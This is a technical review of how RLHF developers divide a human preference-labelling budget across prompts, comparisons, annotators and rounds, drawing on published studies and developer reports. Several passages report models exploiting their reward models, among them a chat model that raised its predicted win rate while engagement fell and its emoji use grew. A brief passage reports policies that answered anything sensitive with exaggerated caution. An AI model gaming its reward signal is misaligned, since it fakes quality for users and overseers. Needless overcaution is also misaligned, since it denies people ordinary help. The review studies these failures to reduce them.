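| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
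| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a reward model lost most of its advantage over guessing within about a month. Policy drift probably isn't the only cause, because the September model would then have kept getting worse, but it did about as well on the December batch as on the October one. New users and new kinds of conversation may also have contributed.

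V12, one version of the chat model, is also an example of exploitation in a real product. It scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time under a reward model based on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time under one based on internal conversations. In a week-long test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis. The developers now aim for a predicted win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

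### Four rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated labelling stops this exploitation. Each of their four rounds worked like this:

1. The current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the simulated annotator and chose the better response.
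3. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these labels.
4. They trained the policy against the small reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO and scored its responses with the large one.

They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds. They measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model with KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model.

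In the first round, the simulated annotator's scores collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergence. They did so even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 labels, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four rounds under every design.

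The experiment gives useful evidence on how to use labels once they are collected. But it doesn't show that four rounds are better than one at the same cost, because none of its plans collects all 4,000 labels in the first round.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the labels from every round. They also tried keeping the training set at a constant size, using either the latest labels or an equal sample from each round. The equal sample did slightly better than the latest labels, although by the fourth round three-quarters of it came from earlier rounds. Old labels may have stayed useful because the policy restarted each round and passed through the same kinds of response again.

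Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from successive rounds worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well by the fourth round as training one reward model on the labels from all rounds. Training one model on all the labels is simpler for a developer who has kept the old ones.

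Restarting the policy from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round began with its faults, and they didn't recover after exploiting the reward model again in the second round. When policies started partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy, average scores improved steadily, but the worst runs still failed to recover.

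Restarting is also risky because a reward model that has adapted to an advanced policy may score an early policy's responses inaccurately. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work, outside language models, in which reward functions learned during training failed when researchers used them to train a new policy from scratch. Pooling labels across rounds should reduce this risk, because the early labels cover responses from early policies.

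### How long old labels stay useful

Labels can become less useful because the policy changes or because people's preferences change. If only the policy has changed, the old labels are still correct, and pooling them with new ones is fairly safe. In Meta's data, adding new batches never reduced accuracy on an older batch by more than about two points. The developers attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

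If preferences have changed, an old label can be wrong. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people who answered moral questions over several sessions. For some participants, models trained on their earlier answers became less accurate over time in three of four settings. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes theory and experiments with drifting preferences, in which giving old labels exponentially less weight kept regret bounded, while ordinary DPO got worse. If the weight halves each round, labels from three rounds ago count for an eighth as much as new ones. Wolf and colleagues' advice to pool all labels doesn't cover changing preferences, because their simulated annotator's preferences stayed the same.

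Ackermann and colleagues try to make old labels relevant to a new policy without collecting more. When they retrain the reward model, they weight each old comparison by the probability that the current policy would write its two responses, divided by the probability that the old policy would have written them. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old policy to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the weight is 6.

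Reweighting can let a few comparisons dominate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old comparisons have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. The dataset is then equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted comparisons by the usual formula, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Reweighting also can't provide information about responses that the old policy never generated.

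In simulations, the full method raised win rates over ordinary reinforcement learning by 9 to 28 points on summarisation and about 3 points on a chatbot task. But reweighting may explain little of this gain. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers flattened the weights so heavily that a pair a billion times less likely under the new policy would keep about 98% of its weight. They also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

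Another option is to let a model label its own new responses. Ackermann and colleagues tested such a method, and it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found a similar problem with image generators. During training, the rank correlation between a fixed automatic judge and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When the researchers retrained the judge each round on new images it had labelled itself, the correlation recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth. If the judge's errors are the problem, new labels have to come from another source.

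*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports better results from adapting a reward model to the current policy's unlabelled responses while keeping the original preference labels. This could keep human labels useful for longer, but it can't detect changes in what people want.

Old comparisons also differ in how quickly they lose value. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 pairs by their usefulness for training at three points in a run. The rank correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5. A developer who keeps only the most useful tenth of a dataset at the start could therefore discard pairs that would be valuable later. Storing labels is cheap, so it is better to keep them all and choose which pairs to train on each round.

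Labels on another model's responses may be even less useful. In *CroCo* (2026), training EuroLLM-9B with DPO on another model's responses improved its score by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. Training it on its own responses worked much better.

Prompts go out of date too. Meta's developers trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. In a test with users, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth. These prompts needed no new human labels, so developers can update them between rounds of annotation without using the labeling budget. But engagement isn't the same as quality, and the result may not apply to a model for coding or medical questions.

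### How often to refresh the responses

Experiments with online DPO suggest that responses should be recent but needn't come from the latest policy. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 user prompts for up to 1,500 steps. They varied how often they copied the latest policy's weights to the model that generated responses. A fixed reward model provided the labels. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two judges.

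| Update of the generating model | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 60.1% |

Updating every ten steps was about as good as updating every step. Even updating every 100 steps was enough on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, but it made training on the user prompts unstable.

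A developer can't copy this schedule with human annotators, because an update every ten steps over 1,500 steps means 150 rounds, and companies that collect human labels have typically worked in weekly batches. Even with the tiny models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 chip, with no wait for annotators. Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm, which updated after every 64 labels, also needed an annotator that answers immediately.

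The responses and the human labels can follow different schedules. A reward model can score new responses continuously, and people only need to judge a sample often enough to keep the reward model accurate. Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment supports updating the responses frequently, but doesn't show how often the reward model needs new human labels. Their responses grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer ones higher, and updating the responses can't correct a bias in the labels.

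### Growing, equal or shrinking rounds

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, directly tested how to divide a budget between early and late rounds. They first trained LLaMA-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, then ran three rounds of DPO with the reward model PairRM as the simulated annotator. In each round:

1. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which gave 28 possible pairs.
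2. For each prompt, the researchers chose the pair with the smallest difference in DPO's implicit rewards.
3. They kept the half of the prompts with the smallest differences, had PairRM label those pairs, and trained the policy on them.

They divided 30,000 prompts among the rounds in three ways and measured each final policy's win rate against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.

| Plan | Prompts in each round | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, PairRM as judge |
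|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 12.05% | 19.06% |
| Constant | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 13.11% | 19.57% |
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 13.49% | 19.41% |

The differences between plans are too small to support Yang and colleagues' recommendation to spend more in early rounds. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the decreasing plan's 0.38-point lead over the constant one equals about three more wins. A win rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of prompts alone, and training with another random seed would add variation. Yang and colleagues report one result per plan, without error bars. PairRM also ranked the constant plan slightly above the decreasing one.

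The increasing plan came last with both judges, which is the most consistent result. But the largest gap is 1.44 points, and with only three plans, the same one could easily come last twice by chance. The paper is also unclear about the size of the budget. It says each policy trained on 30,000 instances, but keeping half the prompts would leave only 15,000 labelled pairs.

The same paper has stronger evidence that the choice of pairs affects whether later rounds help. With 5,000 labelled pairs per round, policies trained on small-difference pairs improved over all three rounds. Policies trained on random pairs improved moderately for one or two rounds and then got worse. The policy's implicit rewards predicted the winner in only about 55% of small-difference pairs, so the labels contained a lot of new information. Policies trained on the pairs with the largest differences did worse than those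 trained on random pairs, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' poor results from a similar rule.

PairRM labels close pairs consistently, but people may not. A small predicted difference can mean that the policy has missed something obvious to a person, or that the responses are almost equal. In the second case, human labels would be noisy and the advantage could shrink.

Yang and colleagues also found that three rounds beat a single round that used all 30,000 prompts. They attribute this to removing less useful pairs, but the three-round plan also used newer responses. The comparison therefore can't show how much the extra rounds helped.

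### Spending early or holding labels back

The main reason to use more of the label budget early is that later data depend on the first policy. If that policy is poor, annotators have to choose between two bad responses. Early labels can also be used more often. If a developer pools labels over four rounds, a label from the first round helps train four reward models, while one from the last round helps train only one. The theory of shrinking batches described earlier also supports spending early, although it allows for a large final batch.

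Yang and colleagues' test may understate this advantage because they trained their policy on 10,000 examples before the first round. A developer starting without such data could lose more by using too little of the label budget at first.

Holding labels back for later rounds is useful because nobody can know in advance which errors the policy will develop. Meta's developers found from user conversations that their model was answering Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model favoured English. They collected extra comparisons to correct this bias and added examples of the failures to the policy's training data. On a difficult test set, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Comparisons collected before the problem appeared would probably have included few useful examples.

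Sun and colleagues' comparison of on-policy and off-policy data also somewhat supports saving labels on fresh responses for later rounds. The table shows length-corrected win rates after two rounds in which PairRM labelled either existing responses from UltraFeedback or fresh ones from the current policy.

| First round, then second | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
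| Fresh, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Existing, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

When only one round was fresh, putting it second rather than first was better by 4 points on Llama and 11 on Zephyr. On Phi-2, putting it first was better by less than a point, but no plan improved that model much. These results are consistent with the case for a strong start, because the existing data provided one. A developer who already has suitable comparisons can use them first and save paid annotation for the improved policy's responses.

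Holding back a small share of the labels for later rounds does little harm. If the reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, holding back 10% raises its early error by about 5%. With a budget of 60,000 labels, that leaves 6,000 for problems that appear later, and the developer can use them in the final round if none do. Holding back half would raise the early error by 41%, which is hard to justify unless the developer expects the policy or its users to change a great deal.

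## What developers report about their own data collection

Saving part of the labeling budget for later rounds works only if annotators are still available then. Constraints like this matter a great deal when developers pay people for labels, but experiments with simulated annotators leave them out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described collecting labels from paid annotators between 2022 and 2024, and Skywork AI, which releases open reward models, did so in 2025.

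Each account shows that a team followed a particular plan and got a useful model. This is weak evidence that the plan was the best, because developers hardly ever trained a second model with the same budget divided differently. The accounts also come from projects that went well enough to publish.

| Collection | Prompts | Responses shown | Labels per comparison | Scale | Rounds | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
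| InstructGPT | 33,207 for training the reward model | 4 to 9 | Usually 1 | Ranking | Mostly one early stage, some later policies; spacing undisclosed | Undisclosed; between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Written by crowdworkers, about four per conversation | 2 | Apparently 1 | Strength of preference, reduced to a plain verdict | Two early stages, then roughly weekly updates for five weeks | About 162,000 comparisons |
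| Llama 2 | Written by annotators; number undisclosed | 2 | Undisclosed | Four strengths, plus a safety category | 14 weekly batches, five versions of the policy | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Llama 3 | Number undisclosed | 2, sometimes plus an edited version | Undisclosed | Four strengths | Six; spacing undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Taken from public datasets | 2 | Undisclosed | Plain verdict | Eight, over about nine months | Fewer than 500,000 pairs checked by people |

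The range for InstructGPT comes from multiplying its 33,207 prompts by the 6 to 36 pairs in each ranking.

### Rankings at OpenAI, pairs at Meta

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to rank several responses at once because this collected comparisons faster. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers explain that they had annotators compare responses in pairs mainly to make their prompts as varied as possible. They thought other methods were worth considering but left them for future work. Neither company tested its method against the other's.

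The two-stage rule seems to favour the opposite of what each company did. About 80% of OpenAI's prompts came from customers trying out an early version of the model. Such prompts are nearly free, which favours one comparison on each, but OpenAI collected several. Meta collected one comparison per prompt, although its annotators wrote the prompts themselves, which favours several.

Meta's choice makes more sense given the length of the texts. Its prompts averaged 31 tokens, or roughly 24 words, while two responses together came to about 350 words. At a typing speed of 40 words a minute and a reading speed of 240, an annotator needs 36 seconds to type the prompt and 88 to read the responses. With the earlier variance ratio of 4, the best number of comparisons per prompt is √(4 × 36/88), or about 1.3. If thinking of a prompt takes another two minutes, the best number rises to 2.7, and Meta would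 probably have done better with a third response.

OpenAI's choice makes sense because each comparison takes less work when a contractor ranks more responses at once. A contractor who has ranked four responses can add a fifth by reading one more text, which yields four more pairs. To keep its prompts varied, OpenAI also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and accepted at most 200 from each user.

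Anthropic and Meta both collected comparisons during conversations, so they covered fewer topics than their totals suggest. Bai and colleagues report about four comparisons per conversation, so Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons came from roughly 40,000 conversations. Follow-up messages take little effort to write but usually stay on the same topic.

### How many people judged each comparison

Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor to save money. They acknowledge that repeat labels could have shown where contractors disagreed. To check whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, they divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the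 held-out group 69.6%. Single labels were therefore enough to learn preferences that these contractors shared, though all had passed the same screening test.

Anthropic also preferred collecting new comparisons to checking old ones. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data from many conversations would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They chose crowdworkers by the quality of their writing rather than by how often they agreed with others. When they later compared about 320 of the crowdworkers' judgments with their own, the judgments matched only about 63% of the time.

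If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the value of a label under the (2*p* − 1)² rule is twice their rate of agreement minus 1. That is roughly 0.26 for Anthropic and 0.45 for OpenAI, so Anthropic would have needed about 1.7 labels to match one of OpenAI's. The comparison is very loose, because the two companies used different material and Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard. Anthropic still trained a much better assistant from these labels, so noisy labels can be useful even when each comparison is judged only once.

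NVIDIA paid for more checking in the datasets it has released. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 samples on several qualities, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently annotated each comparison, from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA kept the three verdicts that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points.

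This procedure produces clean labels but can hide real disagreement. Suppose five annotators give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, where a positive score favours the first response. The three closest scores are 2, 2 and 1, so the comparison passes the test and gets a final score of 2. A reward model trained on that final score can't learn that two of the five people preferred the other response. A developer that pays for five scores should keep all five, even if it trains on the average.

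For its final tests of Llama 2, Meta had three annotators judge each pair of responses to more than 4,000 prompts. Earlier trials with five annotators hadn't changed the results significantly. Meta's use of repeat labels here fits the argument that they are more useful in a small test set than in a large training set.

### What annotators had to decide

Asking annotators the wrong question can waste more of a feedback budget than dividing the labels poorly. About 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, or 27%, came from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make the model behave badly. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there, because Bai and colleagues wanted to explore the model's weaknesses fully. The model learned from this data what to avoid, but not how to answer a difficult request well. At one stage, their policies responded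 to anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and they recommend that others ask annotators to choose the better response.

Anthropic recorded how strongly people preferred a response but used this information only to remove the weakest preferences. Lambert describes Anthropic's scale as having eight points, four on each side, so three of the four strengths remained in the data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' methods, therefore overstates the filtering when it describes Anthropic as keeping a comparison only if one response was considerably better.

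Meta tried to make more use of strength ratings. For Llama 2, its developers subtracted a margin *m* from the reward difference in the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)}}$$

In one version, *m* was 3 when an annotator called a response "significantly better" and 0 when the annotator was unsure. With *m* at 3, the reward model had to score the preferred response 3 points higher to reach the loss that equal scores would give with *m* at 0.

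| Training loss | Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs | Accuracy on near-ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain of about half a point is small, and the largest improvement was on pairs that were already easy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. Meta still collected strength ratings, but used them to select training pairs, keeping only those rated "significantly better" or "better".

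Filtering discards labels that the developer has already paid for. Meta doesn't disclose the share it discarded. If it was 40%, each usable comparison would have cost about 1.7 times the price of a label. The theory gives some support for discarding near-ties, because they reveal little about which response is better. But a developer who expects many near-ties could save money by using a rough reward model to remove likely ones before annotators see them.

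For some prompts, Llama 3's annotators also improved the response they had chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the text. The edited response ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, so one task yielded three pairs instead of one, though the third pair follows from the other two. The main benefit is probably the edited response itself, because it can be better than anything the model would have written on its own. Meta doesn't disclose how many responses annotators edited, how long the edits took or whether spending the same time on more comparisons would have helped as much.

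### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-known example of regular updates, but only 14% of its comparisons came from the weekly stage. Bai and colleagues collected the data in three parts:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A language model before any training on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several responses, usually 16, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
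| Successive policies from reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

They made the updates because the reward model became less reliable at high scores, where it had seen few examples. The latest policy writes responses that score highly, so comparing these responses supplies the missing examples. The comparisons also became harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out verdicts on the first group of helpfulness responses, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

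Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would reduce the usefulness of new comparisons. To counter this, Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. This also let the researchers check whether newer versions were improving, without a separate round of testing.

They then tested the alternative, which is unusual for a developer. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first group and another on about 15,000 from each of the three groups. The two runs used the same settings and covered only helpfulness. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on comparisons from all three groups.

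The test is good evidence that newer and better responses are worth collecting, because the gain didn't come from a larger dataset. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates. A third of the mixture came from picking the best of several responses, which requires only one early reward model. The prompts used in reinforcement learning also differed between the runs, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate. A fairer test of the schedule would compare the mixture with an equal number of labels from only the first two groups.

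### Growing batches at Meta

Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Its developers give a reason similar to Anthropic's: a reward model quickly loses accuracy on responses from a policy whose outputs it wasn't trained on. They set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. They trained only five successive versions of the policy, so not every batch led to a new one, and annotators could work for several weeks between major updates.

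The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The first seven batches together made up 20% of the total, and the last three made up 45%. Meta's developers attribute this growth to hiring more annotators, who also became faster with practice, rather than to a decision to save labels for later rounds. It is therefore not evidence that growing batches work better than equal or shrinking ones.

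For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of collecting labels and retraining. Annotators compared responses from two different models, partly because the models might have different strengths, such as code. Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the responses would resemble those of the current policy. This fits the simulated evidence for pooling old labels when training a reward model. Old responses are a bigger problem for DPO because it trains the policy directly on the labelled responses.

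### What vendors allow

Developers also work in batches for commercial reasons. Lambert says a typical small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The developer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, correcting the instructions, and developers expect to discard more of the early data than of later data. By the fourth or fifth week, they hope to see the model improving.

Batches reduce the risk of paying for unusable labels. With equal batches, each week costs about $83,000. A developer who finds a fault in the instructions after one batch loses up to that amount, instead of up to $500,000 if all the data arrives at once. But the saving depends on testing each batch before the next one begins. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that can't do this and have to keep collecting comparisons from models they don't trust until the contract ends. He thinks developers have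 probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

Vendors also limit how freely a developer can move labels between rounds. They plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and developers must book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. A team that wants to postpone data collection can't always do so. To hold back a tenth of its labels for unexpected problems, a developer therefore needs a contract that allows it or annotators it employs directly. New customers may have less choice, because vendors favour customers with large budgets and well-known names.

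This is a practical reason to collect labels in batches even if the policy doesn't change. A developer who trains only once would still want to inspect the first few thousand labels before buying the rest. The common use of weekly batches is therefore weaker evidence for frequent retraining than it seems.

### Work that developers leave to machines

Developers also have to decide which tasks need people. Meta found that a few thousand good example answers were more useful for training Llama 2 than millions from public datasets, but it stopped collecting them after 27,540. Its developers had compared 180 human answers with the model's own and found the model's were often just as good. They then put more of their annotation effort into comparisons, since people could still judge answers that they couldn't easily improve on.

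For Llama 3, 82% of the human comparisons covered general English, and 13% covered coding, reasoning and tool use. Coding, reasoning and tool use made up 36% of the examples that the model learned to imitate. The difference probably reflects how easily a program can check code or a mathematical answer, although Meta's developers say only that they selected the two datasets differently. Meta also used people very little for long documents because reading them takes so much time. The long-document examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, or roughly two hours of reading.

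The reward model also scored far more of Llama 3's responses than people did. Annotators compared only two responses to each prompt. In each round, Meta's developers typically generated 10 to 30 responses to each of those prompts and used the reward model to select the best one for further training.

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the data NVIDIA used to align the model was synthetic, because human annotation is expensive. Human data can still take up a much larger share of the spending. If exactly 2% of the examples came from people at a dollar each, and the rest cost a cent each, the human examples would account for two-thirds of the spending. A developer with this mix would still have a human feedback budget to divide. Mistakes in the human feedback could also spread further, since NVIDIA used a reward model to filter and rank the synthetic data.

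### Nine months of labels at Skywork AI

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the most detailed figures on price and pace. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 labels over 39 weeks. At the estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, these labels would have cost $8,000 to $82,000 in total. The true cost was higher because some researchers labelled pairs without pay.

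At this pace, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have taken 9 to 14 years. Skywork AI could manage with fewer because people did only a small part of the labelling. The researchers gathered 40 million existing pairs from public datasets, having found that generating new responses would cost too much. They then repeated these steps eight times on a pool of about a million pairs:

1. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain.
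2. Annotators used these notes to check a selection of pairs. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
4. For each human-labelled pair, they looked for similar unlabelled pairs. They took eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one. At a confidence of 90%, they took one.
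5. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The human labels therefore served mostly to find the reward model's weaknesses and guide the machine labels. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

The researchers also tested how much help annotators need by having the same annotators work on three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. Direct evidence on annotation depth from real people is rare.

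| Treatment of the added pairs | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| None added | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| They also saw notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| They also followed the full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain from plain verdicts may be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large to be chance. The researchers don't report the time per label for each version. If the full procedure took five times as long, the fair comparison would have been with five times as many plain verdicts. The case for richer labels here is strongest for factual questions and code, where an annotator without tools may be unable to tell which response is correct.

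Adding 12 million pairs without any of this checking barely improved the reward model, and two other results help explain why. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. Many of the original labels were also wrong. When people checked a sample of the pairs that the automatic filter had reversed, they agreed with the reversal 92% of the time. Adding reversed pairs from the 14 million that the filter had rejected raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Some of these errors may reflect the consistent bias suggested earlier, which more data can't correct.

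This doesn't show that a small human dataset can replace regular updates. Skywork AI's annotators judged old responses from many models, and the researchers weren't trying to keep a reward model accurate while one policy changed over several rounds. The two policies they trained with the finished reward model scored higher than policies trained with earlier open reward models, but that training was a single round.

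The researchers suggest a budget formula that separates human labels from two kinds of machine work:

$$B \approx c_H N_H + c_G N_G + c_A N_A$$

Here *N*_H is the number of human labels, *N*_G the number of machine labels guided by human examples and *N*_A the number of pairs that go through automatic filtering. The *c* terms are the costs per pair, which they set at $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 in an example with a $50,000 budget. One of their plans spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided labels and several million filtered pairs. This plan exceeds the budget, because the guided labels alone use the remaining $25,000. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs.

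The formula gives the cost of a plan but not its value, so it can't identify the best division alone. The researchers recommend around 100,000 carefully chosen human labels, close to the number their own team probably produced. They didn't repeat the whole process with 20,000 or 300,000 labels, which would have taken far too long at 3,000 a week.

### What developers disclose now

Newer reports sometimes disclose less than older ones. OpenAI reported how many of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers and how many from contractors. Meta published the size of every batch for Llama 2, but only percentages by subject for Llama 3. Those percentages show that coding made up 7% of Llama 3's comparisons, but not whether that was 10,000 or 200,000.

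Reporting had not improved much by 2026. According to Lambert, no developer of an open model has published all of its human preference data with an account of how it gathered them. The biggest recent releases of such data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. He also says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. One obstacle is that vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers from releasing what they make with the data.

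Lambert says human work has also shifted towards writing prompts and working on tasks that are difficult for the best models. A count of comparisons would miss much of the spending on that work. Readers would need the hours or money spent on prompts, verdicts and expert work in each round to see how a current developer divides its budget, and none of the collections described here includes those figures.

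## How the best division changes as models improve

Many of the projects in the previous section collected labels on models far weaker than today's. As models improve, their responses get closer in quality and take longer to judge. AI annotators can take over some of the comparisons, and training on feedback may have less left to improve. Researchers have measured parts of all four changes, but none of these studies divided the same human budget in several ways for both weak and strong models. Conclusions about how the changes affect the best division are therefore mostly inference.

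| Change | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Responses get closer in quality | Weaker preferences in the later batches of one project | How much accuracy annotators lose, and how many extra labels that requires |
| Judging takes longer | Longer responses in one project; over an hour per comparison in a test of professional work | A shift towards fewer, more detailed judgments |
| AI annotators take some comparisons | A mixed dataset beat an all-human one on one benchmark | Which comparisons developers should now leave to people |
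| Larger models gain less from feedback | Smaller gains from a fixed reward model; more ways to split data between demonstrations and later training | Less benefit from dividing labels carefully among prompts, comparisons and rounds |

### Closer responses and weaker preferences

The clearest evidence from paid annotators comes from Llama 2's 14 weekly batches, in which annotators rated how much better the preferred response was. *Llama 2* reports that the share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" ratings rose sharply over time, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. A chart shows the trend, but the text gives no percentages. Meta's developers attribute the trend to the model's improvement, which meant annotators more often had to choose between two good responses.

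The better model probably isn't the only cause. Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and the average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. To isolate the model's effect, Meta would have needed the same people to judge responses from early and late versions to the same prompts.

Annotators can change too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for prompt type and website changes, and when they compared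 voters with their own earlier votes.

However, the share of ties didn't change, and in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, neither did the stronger model's share of decisive votes. Voters therefore became harder to satisfy without becoming noticeably worse at telling two answers apart. This makes it more likely that Meta's shift came from the responses and prompts, although Arena's volunteers may behave differently from paid annotators.

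It also means that old comparisons keep their meaning better than old ratings. A developer who asks annotators to rate single responses as bad, normal or good can have them rate some unchanged responses in every round to measure how far their standards have shifted. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The developer needs a fair number of repeat ratings to detect drift. With 1,000 in each round, a share of 17% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the developer could detect several months of drift but not a single month's.

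### What closer responses cost

Under the (2*p* − 1)² rule, a label's value falls from 0.25 to 0.04 when accuracy drops from 75% to 60%. The developer then needs 6.25 times as many labels to get the same information, or 375,000 instead of 60,000.

Nobody has measured a fall of that size as a model improved. The nearest evidence compares strong and weak preferences at one point in time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" preferred it again three days later in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". If the errors on the two occasions were independent, a "slightly better" label would be worth about a third as much as a "much better" one. But the percentages come from 46 and 29 comparisons, so the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points and could be chance.

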